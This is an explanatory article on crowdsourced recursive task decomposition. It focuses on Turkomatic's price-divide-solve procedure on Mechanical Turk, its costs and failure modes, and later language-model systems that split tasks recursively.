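# Worker-led recursive task decomposition in crowdsourcing

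## Paid microtasks and who writes the plan

Crowdsourcing gives work to a large, open group of people instead of to an employee or a contractor. When a job is too big for one person to do in a few minutes, somebody has to break it into pieces, and in most paid systems the person paying for the work does this. In worker-led recursive task decomposition, the workers also do the splitting. A worker decides whether a task needs to be split. If it does, workers write the smaller tasks, and other workers then make the same decision about each of those. The process is called recursive because this step repeats until the pieces are small enough to do. Workers then combine the results.

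The main example is Turkomatic, a 2011 research prototype that ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The evidence about it is limited to a few small trials by the people who built it.

### The marketplace

Mechanical Turk grew out of a method Amazon used internally to divide among many people at once low-skill work that was hard to automate. According to IEEE Spectrum, Jeff Bezos decided that other companies would pay for it, and Amazon opened the service to them in 2005. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master inside its cabinet.

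On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters posted work and paid for it, and workers chose what to do from a list. The unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which Amazon defined in the site's *FAQs* as "a single, self-contained, virtual task" that a worker could complete for a reward. When a worker accepted a HIT, a timer started, and if the time ran out, the HIT went back on the list for other workers. A worker who found an accepted HIT confusing could return it with no effect on their rating. Once the worker submitted an answer, the requester had thirty days to approve it and pay, or to reject it because the answer was wrong or the worker had ignored the instructions. Amazon took no part in that decision.

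Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. She worked on the site and later organised with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. She lists surveys, data collection and content moderation among the tasks, and says the work was typically underpaid.

Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on September 30, 2026, as its *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers on July 30, and news of the full closure broke in late August. Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions, and Amazon is keeping transaction histories available until January 28, 2027. Amazon gave no specific reason for closing the site, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). In The Next Web's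 *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, Krista Pawloski, a data worker and Turkopticon organiser, blamed a long decline in which Amazon put fewer resources into the site while rivals arrived and many workers left for them.

Nobody can now rerun the Turkomatic trials on the marketplace where they took place, so a replication would need another pool of workers. It would also run into workers using language models to do their tasks, a problem that hardly existed in 2011. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* mentions a 2023 study that found many crowdworkers doing this. A list of subtasks from such a worker would be poor evidence of how well people plan.

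### Workflows and what they cost

Around 2010, most requesters used Mechanical Turk for jobs with almost no structure. If a thousand photographs needed labels, the requester posted a thousand HITs, and any worker could do any of them in any order. A job whose parts depend on each other needs a workflow, which is an ordered set of steps by which several workers complete a larger task.

Take a page of handwriting so bad that no single reader can make it all out. A designer might write this workflow for it:

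1. Show a worker a picture of the page, offer five cents, and ask for some progress on it. Any word the worker is unsure of goes in parentheses.
2. Show the picture and the text so far to another worker, with the same offer and the same instructions.
3. Show the old and new versions to three more workers, at one cent each, and ask which is better. Keep the winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until six workers have had a turn at reading.

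At these illustrative prices, the six readings cost 30 cents and the five rounds of voting cost 15 cents, so the page costs 45 cents before Amazon's fee.

The workers never see this plan. Each gets a picture, perhaps some text and a short instruction, and almost anybody who reads the language can take part. The designer had already thought through the whole job, working out that workers do better when they can see earlier guesses and that parentheses let one worker flag doubts for the next. The designer also added a vote because a careless sixth worker could ruin five good turns.

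Few designers would get all of this right at the first attempt. A requester guessed at the steps, wrote a program to post the HITs and carry answers from one step to the next, and ran it with paid workers. The requester then read the results, looked for the point where they had gone wrong, changed the design and paid for another run. In the handwriting case, a first version without the parentheses might fail because one worker confidently types a wrong word and everyone afterwards leaves it alone. Nobody would see the mistake until they compared the output with the page. The price of a HIT, its size and the number of people assigned to it all affected how fast workers took it up and how good their answers were, so changing one setting could spoil another that had been working.

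The programming was also awkward, because the program had to wait for people, sometimes for hours, and a crash could lose answers that the requester had already paid for. Researchers built tools that stored every paid answer, so that a restarted program could resume without buying any of them again. This made repeated testing cheaper, but a person still had to think of the steps. *Automan*, an article about a later system for combining human and machine computation in one program, reports similar problems. Complex or interrelated tasks were hard to orchestrate without full automation, hiring more people to speed up the work cost more money, and someone had to monitor the jobs.

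In *Turkomatic*, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2011) started from the complaint that a complex job on Mechanical Turk required a large investment in dividing the task and designing the workflow before any useful work began.

How much that matters depends on how often the requester will use the workflow. A workflow for transcribing ten thousand pages of bad handwriting can be worth a week of design, but someone who wants a single essay or an itinerary for one trip would do better to write it themselves. By this reasoning, the marketplace was weakest for one-off complex requests, even though it had plenty of workers who could have done each part.

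### Handing the plan to the workers

Alternatively, the requester can post a request in ordinary language and pay the crowd to plan the steps as well as carry them out. Turkomatic did this with a loop in which a worker judged whether they could do the task for a fixed price, and workers then solved the task or divided it accordingly. Other research groups tried intermediate designs, in which the designer fixes the kinds of step and the workers choose how to split the task. If workers can handle all the planning, the requester avoids most of the up-front work, and a one-off request becomes worth posting.

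Planning poses a difficulty because it is a different kind of work from reading a smudged word. For example, a requester might ask for a two-page visitors' guide to a small town, and a worker with no special training would have to plan it.

The worker who plans the task must first judge whether a stranger could write the guide in one sitting, at a price the planner did not set. The worker reading handwriting doesn't have to make this judgment, because the designer fixed the size of the HIT in advance. A planner who underestimates the difficulty leaves the whole guide to one person, who may rush out half a page, while one who overestimates it assigns five people to write a paragraph.

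If the planner decides to split the guide, the obvious pieces are sights, restaurants, history and transport, which people can work on at the same time. But if somebody adds "find the opening hours", nobody can start that piece until another worker has chosen the sights. The planner has to notice which pieces depend on others and say so in the instructions.

An untrained planner is probably most likely to make mistakes in the instructions. "Write about the restaurants" is clear to a person who has just read the request, but the next worker sees only a HIT and may not know which town it is, how many restaurants to cover or who will read the result. That worker can't ask, because Amazon Mechanical Turk told workers not to share a HIT's content or their answers with anyone except the requester, and warned that a requester might take a few days to reply, while the HIT's timer kept running. Amazon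 defined a HIT as self-contained, but in a worker-led system another worker on similar pay has to make it so.

Finally, the planner has to anticipate how the pieces will fit together before anyone has written them. Two writers may both describe the castle while neither mentions the bus, or one may write in full paragraphs and another in fragments. Whoever puts the guide together then has to fix these problems or leave them in.

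Mistakes in planning also do more damage. A bad division can waste every HIT below it, while a bad guess at a word affects one place and can be corrected by the next reader. Bad divisions are also harder to catch. A requester can check a transcription against the page, but a division has no correct answer to compare it with, and its faults may appear only after several people have been paid for completing the parts. Amazon's Masters Qualification, the marketplace's own marker of skill, was little help in identifying good planners. Amazon granted it on measures such as approval rates, time on the site and the variety of work done, and a person could score well on all of them without ever having planned work for others.

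There is a reasonable case for letting workers write the plan. People who have done thousands of HITs know what a stranger will and won't do for a few cents, perhaps better than a requester who has never done one. They have also seen plenty of bad instructions and can probably recognise them. A planner from the crowd can look at the particular request, whereas a designer's workflow has to suit a whole class of requests. None of this shows that such workers plan well, but it makes the idea worth testing. The experiment also interests people outside crowdsourcing because it bears on the more general question of whether people can do complex thinking by working separately on small, meaningful pieces, an idea known as factored cognition.

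### Turkomatic's three publications

Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented Turkomatic three times in about a year, and the emphasis moved as they went.

The first publication is a six-page extended abstract that appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in Vancouver in May 2011. Its subtitle was "automatic recursive task and workflow design for mechanical turk", and it introduced the method and reported initial experiments. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the crowd could create workflows for tasks that were hard for the artificial intelligence of the time, but that the outcome depended heavily on how the requester set up the task. This makes the method much less automatic than the subtitle suggests, because the requester still does some of the design work during setup.

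A paper with nearly the same title followed on August 8, 2011, at a San Francisco workshop run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and was published in the proceedings, *Human Computation, Papers from the 2011 AAAI Workshop*. The paper's main addition was a visual editor that showed the requester the workflow as workers built it and let the requester change it while the job was still running.

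The third and fullest account is *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012), a ten-page paper at the 2012 conference on Computer Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW). It reports two evaluations. Workers who planned without supervision were partly successful, and quality rose substantially when the requester stepped in during planning and execution. The new title fits this result, as "collaboratively" replaces "automatic". The collaboration is between the crowd and the requester, whose planning work the first version had set out to remove.

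## How price-divide-solve turns a request into an answer

Kulkarni and colleagues called Turkomatic's procedure price-divide-solve. The program that runs it posts a HIT and uses the reply to choose which of a few kinds of HIT to post next, so it doesn't need to understand the request.

The steps below are from the 2012 version. The example request is again the visitors' guide to a small town, which was not one of the trials.

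### From the request to the finished text

The program starts by posting a pricing HIT. A worker earns $0.05 for reading the request for the guide and saying whether $0.20 is enough for the job. Saying yes doesn't commit them to writing the guide, because the program then posts the writing as a separate HIT, which somebody else may take.

After a yes, the program posts a solve HIT at $0.20, and a worker writes the guide. This makes the guide a leaf task, meaning one that a worker solves directly instead of it being divided. If the first pricing answer is yes, the job ends here, and the requester gets what one worker was willing to write for $0.20.

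After a no, the program posts a divide HIT, also at $0.20. The worker who takes it sees the same request but writes a list of smaller tasks instead of a guide. Unless the requester steps in, the program passes each item on to other workers as their instructions. For the guide, the list might read:

- Describe the main sights and give their opening hours.
- Recommend four places to eat.
- Explain how to reach the town without a car.

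The worker who writes the list also chooses whether the items are parallel or serial. If they are parallel, the program starts them all at once, and the workers don't see each other's answers. If they are serial, the program finishes the first item before it starts the second, and the second worker gets the first answer along with the instructions.

The three items above can run in parallel. The opening hours depend on which sights are chosen, but both belong to the first item, and a later worker who divides that item can make the two parts serial. A job can therefore mix parallel and serial steps, even if each division uses only one kind.

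The program then treats each item as a new request. "Recommend four places to eat" gets its own pricing HIT, with the same $0.20 in the question, and then a solve HIT or a divide HIT depending on the answer. If a worker divides it, the new items go through the same steps. The result is a task tree, with the original request at the root and the leaf tasks at the ends of the branches. At any depth, only a yes to the pricing question ends a branch, so whether the tree stops growing depends on the workers' answers.

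Workers merge solutions from the bottom of the tree up. Once every item in a division has a solution, the program posts a merge HIT at $0.20. A worker sees the original task and the solutions to its parts, and combines them into one solution. For example, if one person working on the sights item had chosen the sights and another had found the hours, a merge worker would join their answers into a single section. Whoever later assembled the whole guide would receive that section as one piece of text.

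The merge at the root produces the guide the requester receives. This HIT probably takes the most reading, because all the text in the job passes through it, yet it pays the same $0.20 as a merge of two short paragraphs lower in the tree.

### Several answers to the same step

The requester can also pay for more than one attempt at a step, and the number of attempts is called the redundancy. With a redundancy of three, three workers each write their own division of the guide, and one or more voters, paid $0.05 each, choose the best. The requester pays for all three attempts, and the program continues with the winner. Solutions and merges work the same way.

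The vote on a division has to come before the program posts any of its subtasks. If the program followed all three plans and let people compare the finished guides, the first level alone would have nine subtasks instead of three, and six of them would belong to plans the voters would reject. The number of subtasks would multiply again at every further division. Voting early avoids this extra work, but the voters have to judge a plan before they can see its result.

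The pseudocode below is a simplified reconstruction of the whole procedure, not Turkomatic's own code. Capital letters mark the points where the program posts a HIT and waits for people to reply.

```
answer(task, earlier):

    if PRICE(task, earlier) is "yes":
        return best_of(SOLVE, task, earlier)

    plan = best_of(DIVIDE, task, earlier)
    solutions = empty list

    if plan is serial:
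        for each subtask in plan, in order:
            add answer(subtask, earlier + solutions) to solutions
    else:
        for all subtasks in plan, at the same time:
            add answer(subtask, earlier) to solutions

    return best_of(MERGE, task, solutions)

best_of(STEP, task, material):

    candidates = replies from r workers to STEP(task, material)
    if r = 1:
        return the only candidate
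    return the candidate that wins a VOTE among v workers
```

A job begins with `answer(request, nothing)`. `earlier` holds the answers from previous steps of a serial division, `r` is the redundancy, and `v` is the number of voters. `answer` calls itself recursively in two lines. Workers make every decision about content, and everything outside the capitals is bookkeeping.

### How the 2011 and 2012 versions differ

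The August 2011 workshop version used the same loop, but workers first judged whether a person could do the task in ten minutes. The 2012 version replaced this with the question about $0.20. Both questions are meant to identify tasks small enough for one person, but their answers may differ.

The pay rate in *Automan* suggests how differently a worker could answer the two questions. Its system sets pay from the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which comes to $0.06 for thirty seconds of work. At that wage, ten minutes of work would cost about $1.21, and $0.20 would buy roughly a minute and forty seconds. A worker who expected the minimum wage could honestly answer yes to the ten-minute question and no to the $0.20 question. Most workers on Mechanical Turk probably expected less, so the gap was narrower in practice, but the price question still makes the worker consider whether the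 job is worth the money, as well as whether it is short.

The price question also ties the plan to the price, which the requester controls. If the requester raised the price for solving a task to $0.40, workers should in theory accept larger tasks and divide less often. Changing the price would not have this effect in the ten-minute version, because a task takes about as long whatever it pays.

The other change was in how the program accepted answers. The workshop version used a single verifier to check the work, while the 2012 version had workers vote among redundant answers. Voting lets workers choose the best of several answers instead of only judging whether one is good enough, although even the best may be bad. It also requires the requester to pay for several answers.

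These differences make it hard to pool the trials. When a tree from 2012 differs from one from 2011, the new question and the new way of choosing answers may both have contributed, and Kulkarni and colleagues ran too few jobs to separate the two effects.

### What a seven-task essay costs

One of the successful Turkomatic jobs produced an essay from a tree of seven tasks. A worker seems to have divided the root task into three parts, one of which was then divided into three more. That left five leaf tasks, where the writing happened.

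The cost of such a tree follows from the HIT prices. The totals here are the author's arithmetic, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not report them as the actual bill. They assume that:

- every task gets exactly one pricing HIT, even when other steps have several workers;
- pricing and voting HITs cost $0.05 each, and solve, divide and merge HITs cost $0.20 each;
- no HIT fails, so the requester never pays for a replacement;
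- Amazon's fees are left out.

With one worker per step and no votes, the essay takes sixteen HITs:

| Step | HITs | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 7 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Dividing | 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Solving | 5 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Merging | 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| **Whole job** | **16** | | **$2.15** |

The five people who write the essay's parts receive $1.00 in total. The other $1.15 pays for deciding what to write and putting the parts together. So even in a small tree, more than half the money goes to coordination.

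Collecting three answers per step and one vote on each set makes the job much more expensive. Each step now costs $0.65, which covers three answers at $0.20 each and $0.05 for the vote. The nine steps (two divisions, five solutions and two merges) cost $5.85. Pricing adds $0.35, for a total of $6.20 and 43 replies from workers instead of sixteen. Fifteen people now write a part of the essay, and the program uses five of their texts.

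The general formula needs only two facts about the tree. Every task requires a pricing HIT and then either a solve or a divide, and every divided task later requires a merge as well. If N is the number of tasks in the tree, including the root, and D is the number of tasks that workers divided, the cost in dollars is

**C = 0.05N + (0.20r + 0.05v)(N + D)**

where r is the number of answers per step and v is the number of votes on each set of answers. For the essay, N is 7 and D is 2. Setting r to 1 and v to 0 gives $2.15, and setting r to 3 and v to 1 gives $6.20.

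Under the formula, the cost also depends on how we read the arrangement of the seven tasks, but much less than on the number of tasks. If a worker had divided the root into six leaf tasks, D would be 1 and the cheaper version would cost $1.95. If each division had been into two tasks, D would be 3 and that version would cost $2.35.

Amazon would have charged a fee on top of the rewards. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, the last schedule before the site closed, sets the fee at 20% of the reward, with a minimum of $0.01 per assignment (one worker's copy of a HIT). That minimum equals 20% of a $0.05 reward, so on this schedule the fee adds 20% to any tree and raises the two totals to $2.58 and $7.44. Asking ten or more people for the same step would have raised the fee on that HIT to 40%. A different schedule may have applied during the trials.

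The essay was cheap at $2.15, but that price covers only a run in which everything worked the first time. It excludes any earlier failed attempts and the time a requester spent setting up or watching the job.

### Waiting for the answer

The choice between serial and parallel subtasks affects how long the requester waits, but it doesn't change the formula, because the program posts the same HITs either way. If both divisions in the essay are parallel, the longest chain has eight HITs: price the root, divide it, price the part that needs dividing, divide that, price one of its parts, solve it, merge the smaller group and merge the whole. If both are serial, all sixteen HITs must run one after another.

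Each step in the chain includes the time it takes for somebody to accept the HIT, which can be far longer than the work itself. *Automan* traces one run in which workers had thirty seconds to say which of five cartoon characters didn't belong with the others. The run took an hour and ten minutes, mostly because nobody accepted one of the six HITs the system had posted. After 51 minutes the system cancelled that HIT and reposted it with twice the time and pay. A single run on a busy marketplace is weak evidence of typical delays, but a job that has to wait for eight or sixteen workers in succession has many more chances to get stuck this way.

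### The same price at every level

Price-divide-solve has no total budget. When a worker divides a task, each subtask gets the same $0.20 as the original task, at every level of division. In effect, the price determines the size of the leaf tasks but not their number.

As long as the pieces get smaller, a constant price of $0.20 becomes a better offer at each level, and at some point it should be enough. If the root's $0.20 were split among its three parts instead, each part would get less than seven cents, and a part of a part would get about two. Hardly anybody would write a paragraph for that. Because the offer would shrink along with the task, it would also become harder to get a yes to the pricing question at each level, and workers might keep answering no however small the pieces became.

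The disadvantage is that the requester can't know the cost in advance. Whenever a worker splits a leaf task in three instead of solving it, the bill rises by $0.95 with single answers, or by $2.75 with three answers and a vote. Those increases add up quickly if the workers in every branch keep dividing. The following figures, from the same formula, are for trees in which every division is in three and all branches stop at the same depth:

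| Levels of division | Tasks in the tree | One answer per step | Three answers and one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.25 | $0.70 |
| 1 | 4 | $1.20 | $3.45 |
| 2 | 13 | $4.05 | $11.70 |
| 3 | 40 | $12.60 | $36.45 |
| 4 | 121 | $38.25 | $110.70 |

Each extra level roughly triples the cost, and nobody in the system is well placed to notice. A worker who answers a pricing question judges only one task, and neither that worker nor the one who then divides the task has any reason to care what the whole tree costs. Nothing in the procedure stops the spending unless a requester happens to be watching and steps in.

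Other designers of the time did build in a limit. The system in *Automan*, also from 2012, lets a programmer set a budget for each multiple-choice question. The cartoon question had a budget of $8.00 and cost $0.36. Before each round of hiring, the system calculates how many more matching answers are needed to make chance an unlikely explanation for the agreement, and how many answers the remaining money will buy. If the money won't buy enough, the system stops with an OVER_BUDGET error.

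That check works because the system handles only questions with a limited set of answers, so it can count how many workers picked the same one and calculate how many more workers it needs. With five options and a 95% confidence level, three workers who all agree are enough. Three workers who each write a plan for a visitors' guide will never produce the same text, so Turkomatic has to pay people to compare the plans. It also cannot calculate how many subtasks the winning plan will eventually lead to.

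Price-divide-solve could still have a spending limit, but a simple one could waste most of the money. Suppose the requester had capped the essay at $2.00, with one answer per step. The program would have spent $1.95 by the time it reached the last merge, which costs $0.20. It would have to stop there, leaving the requester with three finished sections that had not been merged into an essay.

A better limit would reserve money for merging before allowing a division. A three-way split of the root commits the requester to at least $1.20, even if no worker divides anything further: $0.05 to price the root, $0.20 to divide it, $0.25 to price and solve each of the three parts, and $0.20 to merge them. The program could calculate this minimum for any proposed division and refuse the division if the budget wouldn't cover it. It would then have to post the task as a solve HIT, at a price that a worker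 had just judged too low. The requester would get a complete result for a known sum, but some parts would probably be rushed.

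## Deciding whether to split or solve, and how the trees ended

A branch of a Turkomatic tree ends only when a worker agrees that $0.20 is enough pay for the task. In one of the two evaluations in their 2012 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues left this and every other decision to the workers. No requester edited a plan or discarded a bad answer while the jobs ran, so this evaluation comes closest to testing whether a crowd can plan on its own.

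### The unsupervised trial

The trial covered more than twenty kinds of request. Workers had 20 minutes to finish each HIT, and the program reposted any HIT that nobody completed within five days. A worker who took the full 20 minutes on a $0.20 HIT would have earned $0.60 an hour, so workers had good reason to pick tasks they could finish much faster. Because of the five-day wait, two unpopular tasks in a serial chain could delay a job by ten days or more.

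Most cases failed, Kulkarni and colleagues write, but they give no overall success rate. They published the outcomes of five jobs:

| Request | Tasks in the tree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 7 | Success |
| Essay | 17 | Starvation |
| Reversing a string in Java | 1 | Snap judgment |
| Road trip | 55 | Derailment |
| List of department chairs | 5 | Derailment |

A starved job stalls because nobody takes the remaining tasks. In a snap judgment, a worker declares the original request solvable and one person then solves it undivided. Kulkarni and colleagues defined derailment as a task tree growing without end.

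Kulkarni and colleagues seem to have chosen the five jobs as illustrations, since they come from a much larger set and show four different outcomes. The one success among them therefore doesn't imply a 20% success rate. For the whole trial, a reader can conclude only that fewer than half of the cases succeeded.

The August 2011 workshop trials are consistent with this, although that version still used the ten-minute question. When workers ran those jobs alone, they completed none of the three tasks.

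The published results list the department-chairs job as a derailment, although its tree had only five tasks and its problem was a wrong answer. The label therefore seems to cover jobs that went wrong beyond recovery as well as jobs that kept growing. Of the two derailments in the table, only the road trip looks like runaway splitting.

In the text of their paper, Kulkarni and colleagues say that two essays in the style of the SAT, the US college admission test, succeeded, but their table shows one success and one failure. They may have counted an essay that the table omits, or either the text or the table may be wrong. So few successes have been published that a single essay noticeably changes the record.

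The road trip's 55 tasks were presumably counted when the job stopped, since a tree that grows without end has no final size. If every division had been into three, 18 of those tasks would have been divided and 37 would have been leaves. By the formula in the previous section, finishing the tree with one answer per step and no votes would have cost $17.35 before fees, about eight times as much as the successful essay.

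### Tasks judged too large or too small

One subtask that workers wrote was to "acquire a writing utensil or a computer". This would be a harmless first step in a note to oneself, but it is useless as a HIT because any worker who can read it already has a computer. The requester would still pay one worker to price it and another to do it, and would get no text in return. In a serial division, the writing would also have to wait until somebody had accepted this subtask.

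The payments did little to discourage this kind of plan. A worker earned $0.20 for a division whether it had two items or ten, and other people had to complete the items. A long list may even look more careful than a short one before the results are in.

Some unnecessary splitting probably began earlier, with the pricing question. A worker may say that $0.20 isn't enough because the task is too long, dull or confusing, or because it needs a skill the worker doesn't have. The program always responds by asking someone to divide the task, which only helps if length was the problem. If a worker who can't program says no to the Java request, dividing it into "write the method" and "test the method" leaves two tasks that still need a programmer. If people who can't program keep answering the pricing question, they will keep saying no, and the tree will grow without getting closer to an answer.

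Workers also made the opposite mistake of declaring a large task solvable. An optimistic yes had no downside for a worker, who could leave the work to somebody else. Other workers then ignored the task, and five days later the program posted it again. The loop described above never sends a neglected task back to be divided, so one wrong yes can cause starvation by holding up every merge that depends on it.

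A worker who wrongly splits a small task raises the requester's bill. If a worker wrongly approves a large task instead, it may go days without anyone accepting it, during which the requester pays nothing more but gets no result. If the oversized task is the original request and somebody does accept it, the result is a snap judgment.

A snap judgment not to split a task isn't always a mistake. Reversing a string in Java takes a few lines, which one programmer can write faster than a group could read a plan. A single-task tree would be a poor result for a road trip, but it is right for this request. The outcome label records only that nobody divided the task, so it doesn't show whether the worker judged it well.

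A good leaf task must be small enough for someone to accept at the offered price and large enough to contribute to the final answer. Kulkarni and colleagues left workers to judge that size. The procedure has no maximum depth, and it doesn't check that a subtask is smaller than the task it came from. A worker could divide "plan a road trip" into "plan the route and stops" and "check the plan". The program would accept this, although the next worker would face almost the same job for the same money.

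### How a tree can fail to stop

A simple probability model shows how sensitive such a tree is to the workers' judgment. The model is the author's own, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimated from the trial.

Suppose each task has the same probability q that a worker finds it too large, in which case another worker divides it into b subtasks. With probability 1 − q, a worker solves it and the branch ends. These choices are independent.

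The tree starts with one task. On average it has qb tasks at the next level, then (qb)² at the level below that, then (qb)³, and so on. Adding up all the levels gives the expected size E of the whole tree:

**E = 1 + qb + (qb)² + (qb)³ + … = 1 / (1 − qb), when qb is less than 1**

If qb is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the sum is infinite. This kind of model is a Galton–Watson branching process, first used to study how family names die out. Here, tasks are the parents and subtasks are the children. The splitting eventually stops if tasks have fewer than one subtask on average, but may continue forever if they have more than one.

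| Chance of a split (q) | Subtasks per split (b) | qb | Expected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 3 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | infinite |

With three subtasks per split, the expected size of the tree rises from 4 tasks to 10 when q goes from 0.25 to 0.30, which means only five more workers in a hundred refusing the price. If q stays at 0.25 but the planners write four subtasks instead of three, the tree reaches the limit where its expected size becomes infinite.

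The averages also combine very small jobs with very large ones. At q = 0.25, workers solve three quarters of all requests as a single task, without dividing them. The remaining quarter average 13 tasks each, which brings the overall average to 4. At q = 0.30, the requests that workers divide average 31 tasks.

Above the limit, the same worker habits can produce both trees that stop at once and trees that never stop. If q = 0.5 and b = 3, half of the requests stop at once because the first worker says yes. A tree can either stop at once or split into three branches that all stop, so the chance f that it ever stops satisfies f = 0.5 + 0.5f³. The smallest positive solution is about 0.62. About 38% of the trees therefore grow for ever, and only about 12% both split and finish. A requester who ran a handful of jobs would mostly see trees that stopped at once or kept growing, even if every worker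 behaved in the same way. The five published Turkomatic jobs are too few, and too selectively chosen, to test this.

The main thing the model leaves out is that q should fall with depth, because Turkomatic pays a fixed price, which is a better offer for smaller tasks. Suppose the chance of a split starts at 0.9 for the original request and halves at each level, with three subtasks per split. The expected size is then about 11 tasks, even though nine requests in ten get divided. A constant q can't produce this pattern, because a q high enough to divide most complex requests would also keep the small tasks splitting.

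Price-divide-solve therefore depends on subtasks being easier than their parents. An item such as "acquire a writing utensil or a computer" doesn't help, because another item on the list still requires writing the whole essay. The five published task counts don't include how many workers said no at each depth, so they can't be used to tell whether q fell quickly or slowly.

The model also leaves out other things. Real planners don't always write the same number of subtasks. Choices in one branch are probably related, because a confusing instruction near the top can lead everyone below it to say no. Workers can also ignore a task, neither solving nor dividing it. A tree that would otherwise have grown forever may stop at 55 tasks, or at 17, because workers don't take the remaining ones. A spending limit would also stop it.

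### The same decision in a language model

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, built a very similar loop from calls to a language model. They prompt the model to act as the manager of a fixed number of workers and divide a problem among them. If one worker could solve the problem, the model must answer only "This is a unit problem". Otherwise it writes a list of smaller problems, and the program sends each through the same prompt. They use separate prompts to solve the unit problems and to merge the solutions.

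This design combines the pricing and dividing steps of Turkomatic. In a single reply, the model either declares the problem small enough or gives a plan for splitting it. The prompt limits the number of items in a list and includes worked examples of when to stop splitting. In the examples for one task, a list of five words is a unit problem and a list of seven words is split in two.

The prompt suggests that the model split a problem either by applying the original instruction to roughly equal portions of the data or by writing different steps that work on the same data. Splitting the data guarantees that every subproblem is smaller than its parent. Turkomatic lacked this guarantee, and splitting the work into steps doesn't provide it either.

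Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The main task was to take a list of names, pick out the letter at a given position in each name and write the letters in order. They used 100 problems at each of six lengths. In one setting the prompts contained examples of the same task on lists of other lengths, and in the other they contained only examples of different tasks, such as arithmetic and coding. The last column divides the reported number of calls by the 100 problems:

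| Words in the list | Correct, examples of the same task | Correct, examples of other tasks | Calls per problem, examples of other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% | 4 |
| 10 | 91% | 85% | 4 |
| 20 | 85% | 71% | 10 |
| 50 | 80% | 42% | 17 |
| 70 | 84% | 28% | 26 |
| 90 | 45% | 11% | 25.6 |

The model divided lists correctly 100% of the time in eleven of the twelve conditions and 94% of the time in the other. Most of the errors came from solving the pieces and merging the answers. When the model was given examples of other tasks, its success rate for a single merge fell from 96% at five words to 81% at ninety. These results are weak evidence about planning an essay, however, because a list of names has an obvious place to cut and the pieces don't depend on each other.

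For comparison, Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also had the model reason through the whole problem step by step. They sampled several such answers and had the model choose the most consistent, so that both methods used roughly the same amount of computation. With examples of other tasks, the recursive method did worse on lists of ten words and better on lists of twenty. At ninety words, it took 5.77 hours for the full set, compared with 21.30 hours for repeated step-by-step answers, but it solved only 11% of the problems. On a second task, replacing each word with its length and then reversing the order, the recursive method overtook the step-by-step method between five and seven words.

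Splitting can therefore make an easy problem harder. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues explain this by multiplying success rates. For a recursive answer to be correct, the division, every piece and the merge all have to be correct. The recursive method can't beat a direct attempt unless

**(chance of a correct division) × (chance of a correct merge) > (chance of solving the problem directly)**

This is necessary but not sufficient, because the pieces can still go wrong. Suppose a direct attempt succeeds 60% of the time, while the division and the merge each succeed 95% of the time. With three pieces that each succeed 90% of the time, the recursive answer is correct about 66% of the time, so splitting helps. If each piece succeeds only 85% of the time, the figure drops to 55%, and a direct attempt is better. The calculation assumes that a merge never repairs a bad piece, although the merge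 prompt invites the model to fix mistakes.

They also prove that a recursive answer can be more reliable than a direct one only if each piece is easier to solve than the original problem. The price question in Turkomatic tests neither condition. A worker can correctly say that $0.20 is too little for a task even when dividing the task would make the result worse.

It is also unclear how often the model's judgment stopped the trees. With examples of other tasks, the average numbers of calls at the first five lengths exactly match those of complete trees cut off at a fixed depth. One split into two takes 4 calls: a division, two solutions and a merge. Two levels of splitting take 10 calls if every split is in two, 17 if it is in three and 26 if it is in four. None of these totals includes a call to ask whether a leaf is a unit problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues mention stopping criteria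 besides the model's answer, and the most likely explanation for the call counts is that a depth limit ended most of these branches, though they do not report this.

In the other setting the call counts are irregular, as one would expect if the model sometimes stopped splitting on its own. It made 2,022 calls for the hundred lists of fifty words but only 924 for the lists of seventy, so it worked with fewer and longer pieces. Accuracy was slightly higher on the longer lists, at 84% compared with 80%, so more splitting would not necessarily have helped.

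### Knowing what the solver can do

*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, gives the planner more information before it chooses. The planner is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Before each decision, it looks through a catalogue of tools arranged by function, then decides whether to do the task directly or divide it into two or more subtasks. It can also stop if it judges the available tools insufficient. Turkomatic's pricing question had no such option, so a worker who thought a task was impossible could only say no and send it to be divided.

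Mao and colleagues tested the system on hard tasks from AppWorld, a test environment with 457 tools across nine applications. Every method used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had at most 600 seconds and 100 steps per task:

| Method | How it divides a task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| TaReD | Recursively, after consulting the tool catalogue | 69.3% |
| ReAct | Doesn't divide it; chooses one action at a time | 51.3% |
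| ADaPT | Recursively, but only after a direct attempt fails | 46.7% |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes the whole plan once, then carries it out | 29.3% |

The recursive ADaPT did worse than ReAct, which doesn't split tasks. When Mao and colleagues limited their own recursive method to the short, preselected list of tools that the other three methods used, it completed 51.3% of the tasks, the same as ReAct. In this test, recursion helped only when the agent could find out what tools it had. These results come from the method's own developers, who used one fixed random seed and had to adapt ADaPT to AppWorld themselves.

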